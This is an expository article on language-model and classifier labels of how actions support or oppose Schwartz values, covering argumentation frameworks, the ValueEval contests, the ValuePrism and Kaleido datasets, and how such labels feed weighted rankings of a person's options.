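# Machine labels of how actions support or oppose human values, and their use in personal action rankings

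## What a value label is and how it enters a personal ranking

A value label is a judgement of how one action, or one piece of text, bears on one value. "Pointing out a colleague's mistake supports honesty" is a value label. So is a +1 in a spreadsheet, in the row for pointing out the mistake and the column for honesty. People can write these labels by hand, but language models and trained classifiers can also produce them, which matters when a system has to handle more actions than people are willing to label. Such a system labels each of a person's options for the values it supports or opposes, weights the labels by how much the person cares about each value, and ranks the options by the result.

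### From a situation to a ranking

The labeller receives a description of a situation and a list of actions open to the person. For each pair of action and value, it judges relevance, valence and intensity. Relevance is whether, or how much, the value matters to the action in that situation. For example, protecting the natural environment has little to do with returning a lost wallet. Valence is whether the action supports the value, opposes it, or could do either depending on facts missing from the description. Intensity is how strongly the action supports or opposes the value. A polite fib about a haircut and a forged medical certificate both oppose honesty, but the forgery opposes it more strongly.

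The simplest arithmetic packs these judgements into one number between −1 and +1. The sign stands for valence, the size for intensity, and an irrelevant value gets 0. The person's side of the calculation is her value profile, a list of weights for how important each value is to her. Multiply each label by the weight of its value, add up the products, and the action has a score:

score(a) = w₁ · l(a, 1) + w₂ · l(a, 2) + … + wₙ · l(a, n)

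Here l(a, 1) is the label of action a for value 1, and w₁ is that value's weight. The action with the highest score ranks first.

A single score loses information. A 0 may mean that the value has no bearing on the action, that the action supports the value in one respect and opposes it about equally in another, or that nobody could tell the direction. A person who knew which of these applied might well choose differently.

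Psychological theory gives the multiplication some support. According to Schwartz (2022), whose list of basic values many labelling projects use, a value influences action when it is relevant in the context and important to the actor, and behaviour follows the trade-off among the relevant, competing values. A value with no relevance or no importance therefore has no influence, just as a product is zero when either factor is zero. His account does not give the addition similar support. Whoever builds the system chooses to add the products, which allows several minor considerations to outweigh one major one.

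### A weak business plan

Suppose a friend shows you a weak business plan. Three values are at stake: honesty, the friend's feelings, and their long-term interests. You could criticise the plan frankly, praise it, or give an evasive answer.

| Reply | Honesty | Friend's feelings | Friend's long-term interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Praise | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Evasive answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

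Someone who cares most about the friend's feelings might have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, in the order of the columns. Criticism then scores 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, praise scores +0.2 and evasion scores 0, so praise comes first. For someone who agrees with every label but has weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, criticism scores +0.6, praise −0.6 and evasion 0, so criticism comes first.

Criticism ranks first whenever honesty and the friend's long-term interests together weigh more than the friend's feelings. If the weights add up to 1, the feelings must weigh less than 0.5. The evasive answer never ranks first alone under any profile, because praise and criticism have opposite scores here, so one of them always scores at least 0.

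### Promoting and demoting values

The idea of tying actions to the values they serve predates language models. It comes from research on argumentation in computer science and law, particularly Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). Bench-Capon starts from arguments of the form "do A in these circumstances, because it would promote some good". For example, some people want higher taxes to promote equality, while others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides may accept the other's forecast and regard both results as good, but still disagree about which value comes first, and no further fact will settle that disagreement. Bench-Capon uses the word "audience" for anyone who judges the arguments by a particular ordering of the values.

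His model builds on an existing one that represents a debate as a network, with arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows, and it attaches one value to each argument. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacker. He applies the model to a case from legal philosophy in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. Hal's defence is that a person may use someone else's property to save his own life. The objection is that this infringes Carla's property rights, and the reply is that Hal can compensate her. An audience that ranks life above property dismisses the objection without needing the reply. An audience that ranks property above life rejects the objection because it accepts the reply. Both conclude that Hal may take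 the insulin and should pay for it. They disagree only when somebody adds that a man too poor to pay should still be allowed to live, and that Hal therefore owes nothing even if he has the money. That argument rests on the value of life, so the audience that puts property first can reject it.

Some conclusions therefore hold however the values are ordered. Similarly, in a weighted sum with no negative weights, an action whose labels are at least as favourable as a rival's on every value never ranks below that rival. None of the three replies to the friend has labels at least as favourable as another's on every value.

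Orderings and weights can still give different answers. A profile might give weights of 0.35 to honesty, 0.4 to the friend's feelings and 0.25 to the friend's long-term interests. The feelings rank first, so in Bench-Capon's model the argument for praise defeats both arguments for criticism. The weighted sum puts criticism first, at +0.2, because honesty and long-term interests together weigh more than feelings.

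The label took its modern form a few years later, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007). The paper represents a situation as a diagram of states, with arrows for the moves between them. Each arrow has one mark for each value: + if the move promotes the value, – if it demotes it, and = if it is neutral. Because the marks belong to the move between states, an action's label may depend on what other people do. Frank criticism serves the friend's long-term interests if the friend revises the plan. If the friend takes offence and launches it anyway, the same criticism leads to a different state and may deserve a different label.

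In a later overview chapter, *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. He ranks keeping his possessions above making progress, and progress above friendship with his dog. At the start, only rowing the chicken across promotes a value without demoting one that he ranks higher. Later, rowing the seeds and rowing the dog would both count as progress, and he takes the dog because that also promotes friendship. He gets everything across without planning ahead. This solution depends on a difference in intensity, which plain plus and minus signs cannot record. Rowing a possession back demotes progress less than returning to an earlier state does, and without that difference he would have no reason to prefer the one backward step that solves the puzzle.

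People may differ in how they label actions as well as in how they weight values. In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) extend their model to record that agents may disagree about what counts as promoting a value. One person may think that a tactful silence is compatible with honesty while another thinks it is a small lie, and adjusting the weights cannot capture that disagreement.

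### Schwartz values and the value profile

The values in the business-plan example are specific to that problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that problem-specific lists remain common in their field because a very general list often suits a particular problem badly. A classifier that has to work across thousands of texts still needs a fixed list, and many projects take theirs from Schwartz. He defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His original theory had ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range into 19, and their tests on 6,059 people in ten countries supported the finer distinctions.

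| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas |
| Self-direction: action | Freedom to decide what one does |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power: dominance | Control over people |
| Power: resources | Control through wealth and other resources |
| Face | A good public image, no humiliation |
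| Security: personal | Safety in one's immediate surroundings |
| Security: societal | Safety and stability in the wider society |
| Tradition | Upkeep of cultural, family or religious customs |
| Conformity: rules | Compliance with laws and obligations |
| Conformity: interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming others |
| Humility | Recognition of one's own insignificance |
| Benevolence: dependability | Being reliable and trustworthy to one's group |
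| Benevolence: caring | Welfare of the people in one's group |
| Universalism: concern | Equality, justice and protection for everyone |
| Universalism: nature | Preservation of the natural environment |
| Universalism: tolerance | Acceptance of people unlike oneself |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. This is only a general tendency, so particular actions still need their own labels. In the business-plan case, the friend's feelings come closest to interpersonal conformity and the friend's long-term interests to caring. These two values are near each other on the circle, but frank criticism brings them into conflict. Honesty is not a separate value on the circle. The closest is dependability, whose description mentions trustworthiness.

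A questionnaire turns this list into a profile. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and mark how much that person is like them. The fullest current version, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 57 items, three for each value on average, and takes most people four to eight minutes (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). Its reliability, a measure of how well the items for one value agree, averages 0.72 across the 19 values, with a low of 0.48. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) presents a shorter, 20-item scale, which entered the European Social Survey with its 2025–26 round. The item "It is important to this person never to make other people angry" measures interpersonal conformity, and "It is important to this person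 to help the people close to them" measures caring. The shorter scale has only one item for all but one of the 19 values, so one careless answer can change a value's weight.

GESIS, the German social-science institute, publishes a scoring guide for the survey's earlier 21-item scale. The guide reverses the answers so that 6 means "very much like me" and 1 means "not like me at all", then takes the mean of the items for each value. It recommends centred scores for analysis. *Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) & Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI)*, the instructions for two short inventories, describes centring as subtracting a person's mean answer from each of their answers. This removes the difference between people who agree with everything and people who agree with little, and leaves their priorities.

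Choosing between raw and centred scores can change which action a ranking system puts first, even when the person's answers and the action labels stay the same. Suppose a respondent scores 5 on dependability, 6 on interpersonal conformity and 4 on caring, with a mean of 3.5 over all items. If these stand in for honesty, feelings and long-term interests, raw scores give frank criticism 5 − 6 + 4 = +3, and criticism ranks above praise. Centring reduces the scores to 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5, so criticism gets −0.5 and praise ranks first. Subtracting a constant from every weight lowers an action's score by that constant times the sum of its labels, which penalises any action with more pluses than minuses. Centring also gives a negative weight to every value below the person's average, so an action would lose points for supporting something she cares less about. Researchers designed these scores for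 relating values to attitudes and behaviour, and even for that purpose the manual *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) separates analyses that should use centring from those that should not. Using the scores as weights in a sum therefore requires choosing a zero point and justifying it.

The questionnaires also leave out context on purpose. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a particular setting, such as work, may vary around her general ones. Priorities can also shift with events. When Sommer and colleagues tested their scale in interviews, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were at present, and the team added "now" to the instructions.

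### Expressing a value and promoting it

A label for the values a text expresses can be badly wrong for the values an action promotes, and vice versa. Suppose you think a plan is weak but tell your friend, "Honestly, I think this plan is brilliant." The sentence expresses honesty, but saying it opposes honesty.

Many classifiers learn from labels of the values a text expresses. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes ValueEval, a contest in which such classifiers identified whether an argument "resorts to" a value. One example in the paper argues against ending economic sanctions because sanctions provide security. Its labels correctly include societal security, since the argument draws on that value. A system that read this label as a judgment of the proposed action would conclude that ending sanctions supports security, the opposite of what the argument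 claims.

Preparing the data can also remove direction. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) use training sentences with separate marks for values that are attained (fulfilled) and constrained (hindered), but merge the two into a single mark for "expressed". This is reasonable for identifying what a text is about, but a report of a poisoned river and a report of its clean-up would then both count as expressing care for nature. A classifier trained on such data gives a ranking no information about whether a value is fulfilled or hindered. Keeping the two marks separate would restore direction, but only for what the text reports, which may not be the effect of any action the reader is considering.

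Other collections come closer to what a ranking needs. Kiesel and colleagues describe ValueNet, which gives one-sentence descriptions of everyday social situations a "utility" between −1 and +1 for Schwartz's ten original values. ValuePrism, a collection of machine-written labels, treats relevance and valence as separate judgements.

### How a label can be wrong

A labeller can miss a value, such as entering 0 instead of +1 because it overlooks that frank criticism serves a friend's long-term interests. It can invent a value, such as marking the criticism as an attack on tradition when nothing in the situation concerns tradition. It can get the sign wrong and record that the criticism spares the friend's feelings. It can also get only the intensity wrong, treating a passing disappointment as a deep hurt. On a scale from −1 to +1, a wrong sign can put the label off by as much as 2, while a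 missed or invented value puts it off by at most 1. The effect on the ranking depends on the weights and the gaps between the scores.

Argumentation research had a version of this list before anyone trained a classifier for the purpose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach a set of critical questions to every argument for an action. One is whether the goal really realises the value claimed for it. If it doesn't, the value is invented. A stronger version is whether the action in fact demotes that value, which would be a wrong sign. Two more can identify missed values by checking whether side effects promote or demote some other value. No question is specific to wrong intensity, because the scheme only marks a value as promoted (+), demoted (–) or unchanged (=).

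These count as errors only if there is a correct label to compare them with. The correct label is fairly easy to determine for the poisoned river, but for the tactful silence it may depend on whose idea of honesty is used. In that case, a label that matches most people's judgement can still be wrong for the person whose options are being ranked.

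## Shared tasks that score classifiers against human annotations

A shared task is a research contest in which organisers publish texts that people have labelled, teams train classifiers on them, and the organisers score each classifier on other texts whose labels they withheld. The human labels count as correct by definition. Two such contests, ValueEval 2023 and ValueEval 2024, used Schwartz values as labels, and researchers still use their data to compare methods.

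Both contests rank entries by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true labels that it finds). F1 is low if either one is low. The overall score averages over the values, weighting each equally however rare it is.

### ValueEval 2023: values behind arguments

The first contest built on Webis-ArgValues-22, a collection of about 5,000 arguments. According to *EAVIT* (2025), a paper on detecting values with language models, the work on that collection was the first to set up the task systematically. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, roughly doubled the collection to 9,324 arguments. Most came from a dataset on controversial topics in the United States, and the rest from sources including a European citizens' forum and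 an Islamic religious text. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance that shows whether the premise is for or against the conclusion. Three crowdworkers labelled every argument for 54 specific values, which the organisers grouped into 20 categories: the 19 Schwartz values and objectivity.

The classifiers had to predict whether an argument "resorts to" a value. *Human Value Detection (ValueEval)*, a set of workshop slides by Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024), explains the idea with an argument for a universal basic income, whose premise is that it would make many people's lives more secure. Asking why that is true leads to further facts, while asking why it is good leads to a value, namely that it is good when people have personal security.

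Kiesel and colleagues received entries from 39 teams, which competed under the names of ethicists. The winning team, Adam Smith, combined 12 transformers, which are neural networks pre-trained on large amounts of text. Six were versions of DeBERTa and six of RoBERTa, and the team fine-tuned them by training them further on the labelled arguments. For each value, the team averaged the 12 predicted probabilities and assigned the value if the average passed a threshold. This scored 0.56, compared with 0.42 for a single fine-tuned BERT, an older transformer, and 0.26 for a rule that assigned every value to every argument. The team later found that combining just three of the 12 models did slightly better than combining all of them. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report comparable results from one fine-tuned language model, Llama-2-7B.

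Care for nature was the easiest value to detect, with a best score of 0.87. No team scored above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Nature is probably easier because arguments about it tend to name their subject, such as pollution, while an argument can appeal to someone's public image in almost any words. The top five teams all detected the same 44% of the true labels, some but not all detected another 30%, and none detected the rest.

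The labels record only whether an argument appeals to a value, so these scores do not show whether a classifier can tell support from opposition. One shortcut is to use the argument's stance, so that an action counts as supporting any value appealed to in an argument for it and opposing any value appealed to in an argument against it. For the earlier argument about sanctions, this correctly gives the result that ending them opposes security.

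The shortcut fails on another argument in the same data, against cracking down on unreasonably high incomes. The premise is that regulating income is useless if income is not the key to a person's standard of living, and the labels are personal security and universal concern. The shortcut would record that the crackdown opposes both values, but the arguer claims only that it would do nothing for them, so the score should be 0. Even when the shortcut works, it gives the arguer's opinion of the action, and someone on the other side may appeal to the same value.

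### ValueEval 2024: attained and constrained values

*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes the second contest, which added direction to the value labels. The data came from ValuesML, a project in which more than 70 value scholars labelled 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Software split the texts into 74,231 sentences. The annotators marked which of the 19 Schwartz values a passage refers to and whether it attains each one, constrains it, or leaves the matter unclear. Only 0.2% of cases ended up as unclear. Partial attainment counts as attainment, so the label can hide a setback to the same value.

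A value also counts as attained if the text presents it as something that *should* be fulfilled. *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (Yunis, 2024) gives two examples labelled for universal concern. A sentence about victims' relatives meeting to mourn and campaign for justice is labelled "attained", while one about relatives who had hoped for justice that never came is labelled "constrained". Nothing in the first example shows that the relatives got justice. A system that ranks actions would have to separate a call for justice from an effect on justice, but the ValuesML labels do not distinguish them.

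In the first subtask, detection, a classifier had to find the values that each sentence refers to. In the second, direction, it had to decide whether the sentence attains or constrains those values. Teams submitted two numbers for every sentence and value, one for "attained" and one for "constrained". For detection, the scorer adds the two numbers and counts a sum of at least 0.5 as a prediction that the sentence refers to the value. For direction, it considers only the pairs of sentence and value in which the human annotators found a reference, and takes the larger number as the answer.

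Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the contest's web page, gives an example in which a classifier scores a sentence 0.1 for "face attained" and 0.2 for "face constrained". Because the scores add up to only 0.3, the classifier is predicting that the sentence does not refer to face. Because the second score is larger, it is also predicting that the sentence constrains face. If the annotators marked the sentence as constraining face, the classifier is wrong in the first subtask and right in the second.

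| Entry | Method | Detection | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierocles of Alexandria | Fine-tuned, original languages | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | Fine-tuned, original languages | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Philo of Alexandria | Fine-tuned, English translation | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Edward Said | Fine-tuned, English translation | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| SCaLAR NITK | Fine-tuned, English translation | 0.28 | 0.77 |
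| Erich Fromm | GPT-4o with a prompt, English translation | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| BERT baseline | Fine-tuned, English translation | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| John Shelby Spong | English translation | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Random baseline | Random numbers | 0.06 | 0.52 |

According to the workshop slides, teams "largely ignored" the direction subtask. Five of the six teams that described their systems did predict directions, but most teams put their effort into detection. The rules let teams skip direction by entering 0 for "constrained" throughout. Working on direction also brought little gain, since the best entry scored 0.83 and the BERT baseline that the organisers gave teams scored 0.81.

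The GPT-4o entry scored 0.70 on the direction subtask, although its team did not attempt it. The team entered 0 for "constrained", which amounts to answering "attained" every time. If about 54% of the references are attained, that answer has a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.70. The best direction score is only 0.13 higher than this.

### One direction per sentence

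Yunis's entry, listed as Arthur Schopenhauer in the table, shared the top direction score and used separate models for the two subtasks. The direction model labels a sentence "attained" or "constrained" without information about which value is in question, so every value in the sentence gets the same direction. Yunis trained the model only on sentences that refer to a single value in a clear direction.

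This simplification has little effect in the contest, where only about 6% of sentences refer to more than one value. It would be a serious problem in a personal ranking, which has to weigh the values an action supports against those it opposes. Frank criticism of the business plan, for example, supports honesty but opposes concern for the friend's feelings. A model with one direction per sentence would label the criticism as supporting every value involved or opposing every one, so the ranking couldn't take the trade-off into account.

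*Philo of Alexandria at Touché* (Yeste, Coll-Ardanuy and Rosso, 2024) describes a model without this limit. It receives a sentence and the name of one value, so it can give different directions for different values in the same sentence. It scored 0.82, slightly below the simpler model. A ranking of actions needs this ability most, but it barely improves scores on the contest data.

### Why 0.83 overstates the accuracy of the full chain

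The direction subtask gives systems the values each sentence refers to, but in actual use a system has to detect a value before its direction can matter. A system can therefore score well on direction even if it detects values poorly. The entry named John Shelby Spong scored 0.81 for direction but 0.07 for detection, which is hardly better than random numbers.

A short calculation gives a rough score for the two steps together. Let C be the number of correct labels, P the number of labels that the classifier assigns, and T the number of true labels. For a single value,

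F1 = 2C / (P + T)

If a label counts as correct only when its direction is also right, C shrinks while P and T stay the same. The new score is the old one multiplied by q, the share of correctly detected references whose direction is right. Using the direction scores as estimates of q gives 0.83 × 0.35 = 0.29 for Arthur Schopenhauer and 0.77 × 0.39 = 0.30 for Hierocles of Alexandria.

These figures are approximate because an F1 score of 0.83 is not quite the same as being right 83% of the time, and because the references a system detects may have clearer directions than the ones it misses. But even if a system got every direction right, its combined score could not exceed its detection score.

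The direction subtask also leaves out every value that a classifier wrongly detects, so these errors don't affect the 0.83. A ranking system would still give each of these values a plus or a minus and add it to the action's score.

### Rare values and uneven annotators

Humility appears in about 0.2% of the sentences, or roughly 30 of the 14,569 in the test set. Every value has equal weight in the overall detection score, so those 30 sentences affect it as much as the roughly 1,150 that refer to societal security. Yunis removed humility from the training data because early models could not predict it with any accuracy. The winning entry scored 0.00 on humility. The best score, 0.15, came from GPT-4o, which used the annotators' description of the value and no training examples.

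The winning entry also scored poorly on values that matter in everyday choices. On the three values closest to the business-plan example, it scored 0.33 for dependability, 0.24 for interpersonal conformity and 0.34 for caring. News reports and manifestos seldom discuss what one person owes a friend. According to the definitions on Touché's page, caring covers only people close to the individual and will therefore seldom appear. A classifier trained on descriptions of personal situations might do better on these values, but we cannot estimate by how much from the contest.

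The drop from 0.56 in 2023 to 0.39 in 2024 does not mean that classifiers got worse, because the values were rarer in the 2024 data and rarer values are harder to find without false alarms. The rule that assigns every value to every text scored 0.26 in the first contest and 0.06 in the second, which implies that the average value applied to about 15% of the arguments but only 3% of the sentences. The type of text also affects scores. The organisers ran the 2023 winner on the 2024 data without retraining it, and it scored 0.20, below the BERT baseline. It had already dropped to 0.27 in 2023 on arguments from *New York Times* articles. Short descriptions of possible actions are another type of text, so neither contest's scores apply directly to them.

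The annotators often disagreed. The 2024 overview measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.546 overall, ranging from 0.367 for the German texts to 0.696 for the Greek ones. Careless work is unlikely to be the main reason, since these annotators were trained value scholars, and raters of social media posts disagree as well. The figures are for the labels before team leaders discussed the disagreements and settled on one final answer. When a classifier's label differs from that answer, it may still match the label an annotator originally gave.

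Each language had its own team of annotators, and the teams assigned labels at very different rates. They found at least one value in 30.4% of French sentences and 85.9% of Hebrew ones. They marked dominance in 1.6% of English sentences and 12.2% of Hebrew ones. Some of this variation must come from the texts, since each country has its own parties and news, but the organisers' slides also list differences between the teams' annotations as a challenge of the data.

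A model that reads the original languages can learn that Hebrew sentences usually have labels and French ones usually do not, while a model that reads only English translations has much weaker clues to the source language. The two best teams in the detection subtask used the original languages, and the winner had a separate output layer for each. Their lead may partly come from fitting the habits of each language's annotators. It may also come from avoiding translation errors, which was Yunis's reason for using the originals.

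### Thresholds and broader categories

Three 2026 papers by Yeste and Rosso use the English version of the 2024 data. All three merge the labels "attained" and "constrained", so they provide no new evidence on how well classifiers distinguish the two.

The simplest improvement came from lowering the threshold for assigning a label. A classifier normally assigns a value when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5, but the probability for a rare value may seldom get that high. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) lowered the threshold for a standard DeBERTa model, using separate validation data to choose the new one. This alone raised the model's F1 score from 0.282 to 0.315. Averaging several models brought it to 0.332. Adding word lists, topic information and neighbouring sentences made no reliable difference.

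The classification threshold sets the balance between missed values and falsely detected ones. The threshold that maximizes F1 may not produce the best ranking, because one falsely detected value with a large weight in someone's profile could distort their ranking more than several missed values with small weights.

The same paper also reports results on an easier task, detecting whether a sentence refers to any value at all. A DeBERTa model scored about 0.73, much higher than the scores for individual values. However, answering "yes" every time would already score 0.67, because about 51% of the test sentences refer to some value.

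In February 2026, Yeste and Rosso tested whether classifiers benefit from the higher-order categories into which Schwartz's theory groups the 19 values. Openness to change, for example, includes self-direction and stimulation, while conservation includes security and tradition. It might be easier for a classifier to recognise the category first and then choose among its values. They built such a system with a hard gate, so the second step cannot assign any of a category's values unless the first step detects that category.

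The categories were only moderately easy to detect. The easiest pair, growth and self-protection, averaged 0.58, and openness and conservation averaged 0.42. The gates did not reliably improve the detection of individual values, and for several groups of values they made it significantly worse. When the first step misses a category, the second step can't recover any of the correct values in it.

A further gate, which first removed sentences that seemed to refer to no value, had a problem similar to that of the direction subtask. The score for growth and self-protection was 0.77 on the validation sentences that passed this gate, while a direct classifier scored 0.58 on all validation sentences. On the full test set, the gated and direct systems both scored 0.58. The apparent gain came from leaving out sentences on which the system could have made mistakes. Yeste and Rosso ran each system only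 once and advise caution about differences of 0.01 or 0.02, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.58 is far larger.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

A language model can label values from written instructions, without training on the contest data. Mishra and Morren (2024), who submitted the GPT-4o entry, compared this approach with fine-tuning in *Eric Fromm at Touché*. They first tested their models on selected sentences, about half of which referred to the value in question. GPT-4o scored 0.48 when given only descriptions of the values, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.63 when its prompts also included examples. On the contest's test set, GPT-4o scored 0.25 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.23. They suggest that the distribution of values and words in their selected sentences was very different from that of the test set.

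A lower share of relevant sentences can by itself cause a fall of this size. For example, a classifier might detect 70% of the sentences that refer to a value and wrongly flag 20% of the others. If half of all sentences refer to the value, its precision is 0.78 and its F1 score is 0.74. If only 2% do, false alarms far outnumber correct labels, and the same classifier's precision falls to 0.07 and its F1 score to 0.12. Tests of an action labeller should therefore use a realistic mix of relevant and irrelevant values.

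Fine-tuned models also did better in the first two of the 2026 papers, which limited every system to one consumer graphics card. The February paper scored each method separately on the values within each category. On the growth values, the language model Gemma 2 9B scored at best 0.201, and the best group of fine-tuned DeBERTa models scored 0.303. On the self-protection values, the scores were 0.254 and 0.342. Adding Gemma to the DeBERTa group raised the self-protection score to 0.353, which suggests that the two kinds of model make somewhat different mistakes.

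A third paper, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, May 2026), included larger language models, with 12 to 123 billion parameters, and varied what each model received along with the sentence. Replacing the single sentence with the full document raised the F1 scores of two fine-tuned DeBERTa models by 0.025 and 0.038 but did not consistently help the prompted models. Short passages that defined the values, or explained how to tell similar ones apart, helped both kinds of model more reliably. Yeste and Rosso also tried passages chosen at random from the same collection. The prompted models gained from passages relevant to the sentence, while the fine-tuned models seemed to benefit from any material about the values.

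Larger models did not reliably do better in either group. The largest, Mistral Large, dates from July 2024, so the comparison does not show how the strongest current language models would score on the same sentences.

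## Human checks of machine-written labels

In the ValueEval contests, people wrote the labels and classifiers tried to reproduce them. A language model can also write the labels for people to check, which makes a much larger collection affordable. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to build such a collection, ValuePrism, then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to produce similar labels. Unlike the contest labels, these labels show whether a value counts for or against an action.

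### How GPT-4 wrote ValuePrism

The situations came from the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gave moral verdicts on whatever users typed in. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million entries. They filtered out questions, entries that did not describe an action and entries unrelated to morality, and cut back the large share of sexual and offensive material. About 31,000 situations remained, ranging from stealing bread for a starving father to calling your dad on his birthday.

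For each situation, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that people might consider, even if they conflicted. The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims against others, and duties as obligations to others. GPT-4 explained each item in one to three sentences and marked whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. This produced about 218,000 items (97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties), or roughly seven per situation, for a little over $1,000. Sorensen and colleagues chose GPT-4 for its breadth. They found they could write more precise lists themselves, but GPT-4's lists often covered more.

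GPT-4 wrote that your wife's well-being supports driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get her to a hospital, while safety and respect for the law oppose it. It marked honesty as "either" for using a friend's coupon, because the friend may or may not have given permission. But it also marked inclusivity as "either" for giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, because the gift might do little for deaf students. "Either" can therefore mean that the direction of the effect depends on unknown context or that the effect is weak, and the collection has no separate mark for intensity.

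### How Kaleido learned relevance

Kaleido is a fine-tuned version of the open language model Flan-T5. Its main version has 3 billion parameters, and the others range from 60 million to 11 billion. It learned to generate values, rights and duties for a situation, to judge the relevance and valence of a given item, and to explain how the item connects to the situation.

Sorensen and colleagues took the valence examples directly from GPT-4's output. GPT-4 had listed only relevant values, but training a model to judge relevance also requires irrelevant ones, so they added values from other situations and labelled them irrelevant. These make up about half of the relevance examples. One pairs answering a friend's phone call in your free time with a "duty to seek alternative solutions", and the expected answer is that the duty is irrelevant.

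Some borrowed values may be relevant, since GPT-4's short lists leave things out, but most probably have little to do with the situation. Kaleido's training therefore includes many obvious mismatches to reject but no comparisons of which of two relevant values matters more. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model actually learns to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a value. The 3-billion-parameter model does this well, with 88.4% accuracy on test data.

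To label a new action, the full system generates 100 candidate items, then drops those with low relevance scores and those that closely resemble items it has already accepted. With the 3-billion-parameter model, about eight items remain on average.

### What the raters approved

The largest human check covered a tenth of ValuePrism's situations. Three crowdworkers saw each item with GPT-4's explanation and answered yes or no to whether the item was good (relevant, sensible and reasonable) and whether its valence was correct. All three rated the item good in 91% of cases and the valence correct in 87%.

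Unanimous approval was easy to reach because individual raters approved 97% of the items and 95% of the valences. If each rater had rejected labels at random at these rates, all three would still have approved 91% of the items (0.97³) and 86% of the valences (0.95³). When one rater rejected a label, the others seldom rejected it too. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa is often low when almost all the answers are the same. The check is good evidence that glaring errors are rare, but it does little to identify which labels are wrong.

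The instructions also made approval easy. Raters had to approve an item they disagreed with if someone else could find it reasonable, which suits a collection meant to cover many viewpoints. For valence, they had to judge whether the label was correct "based on the provided explanation", so a label could pass because it matched a mistaken explanation.

Another check compared GPT-4 with five sizes of Kaleido on about 700 items from 100 test situations, with three raters for each label. The raters judged 92.0% of valences correct for the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido and 93.1% for GPT-4. The figure for the smallest Kaleido was 72.3%, so the raters were willing to reject labels. Kappa for valence was 0.345, still modest but much higher than in the first check.

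Kaleido's relevance scores matched people's judgements much less closely. For each of these items, Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 judgements of whether it was relevant, and compared the share of people who said yes with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on model size, and was lowest for the largest model. A correlation of 0.30 means that the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in that share.

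One reason may be that there was little variation to predict. The items came from GPT-4's lists, so they had already been judged relevant once. The raters agreed on relevance 90.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.073. Together, these figures imply that about 94% of the answers were the same, presumably "relevant". Kaleido's score could work better for filtering out values unrelated to an action than for grading the rest.

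A comparison of whole lists provides some evidence for this. For each of 200 situations, two raters chose between a list from Kaleido and one from GPT-4. Without the relevance filter, Kaleido's lists averaged 11.2 items and won 51.9% of the comparisons. With the filter set to let more through, they averaged 11.1 items and won 58.0%. The filter seems to have improved the choice of items, but each version received about 400 judgements, so chance alone could produce a gap of this size.

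### Whether people share the labels

A particular person may not accept a label even if it is reasonable. To study this, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 annotators in the United States from varied backgrounds. They asked the annotators whether they personally agreed with claims such as "giving credit ensures a fair distribution of recognition", as each claim related to the action. The study collected about 31,000 answers on 683 items in 100 situations.

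On average, the annotators agreed with 81% of the claims. With about seven claims per situation, a person would typically reject one or two. Some of these rejections concern the label, but others may concern how much weight the person gives the value. One claim about giving people things for free was that people should earn what they receive. Eight of nine conservatives agreed, compared with four of 16 liberals. A liberal who rejected the claim might accept that free gifts oppose personal responsibility but care little about that value. In that case, the label is fine, and the person's value profile should account for the disagreement. The yes-or-no question does not distinguish between a wrong label and a value the person cares little about.

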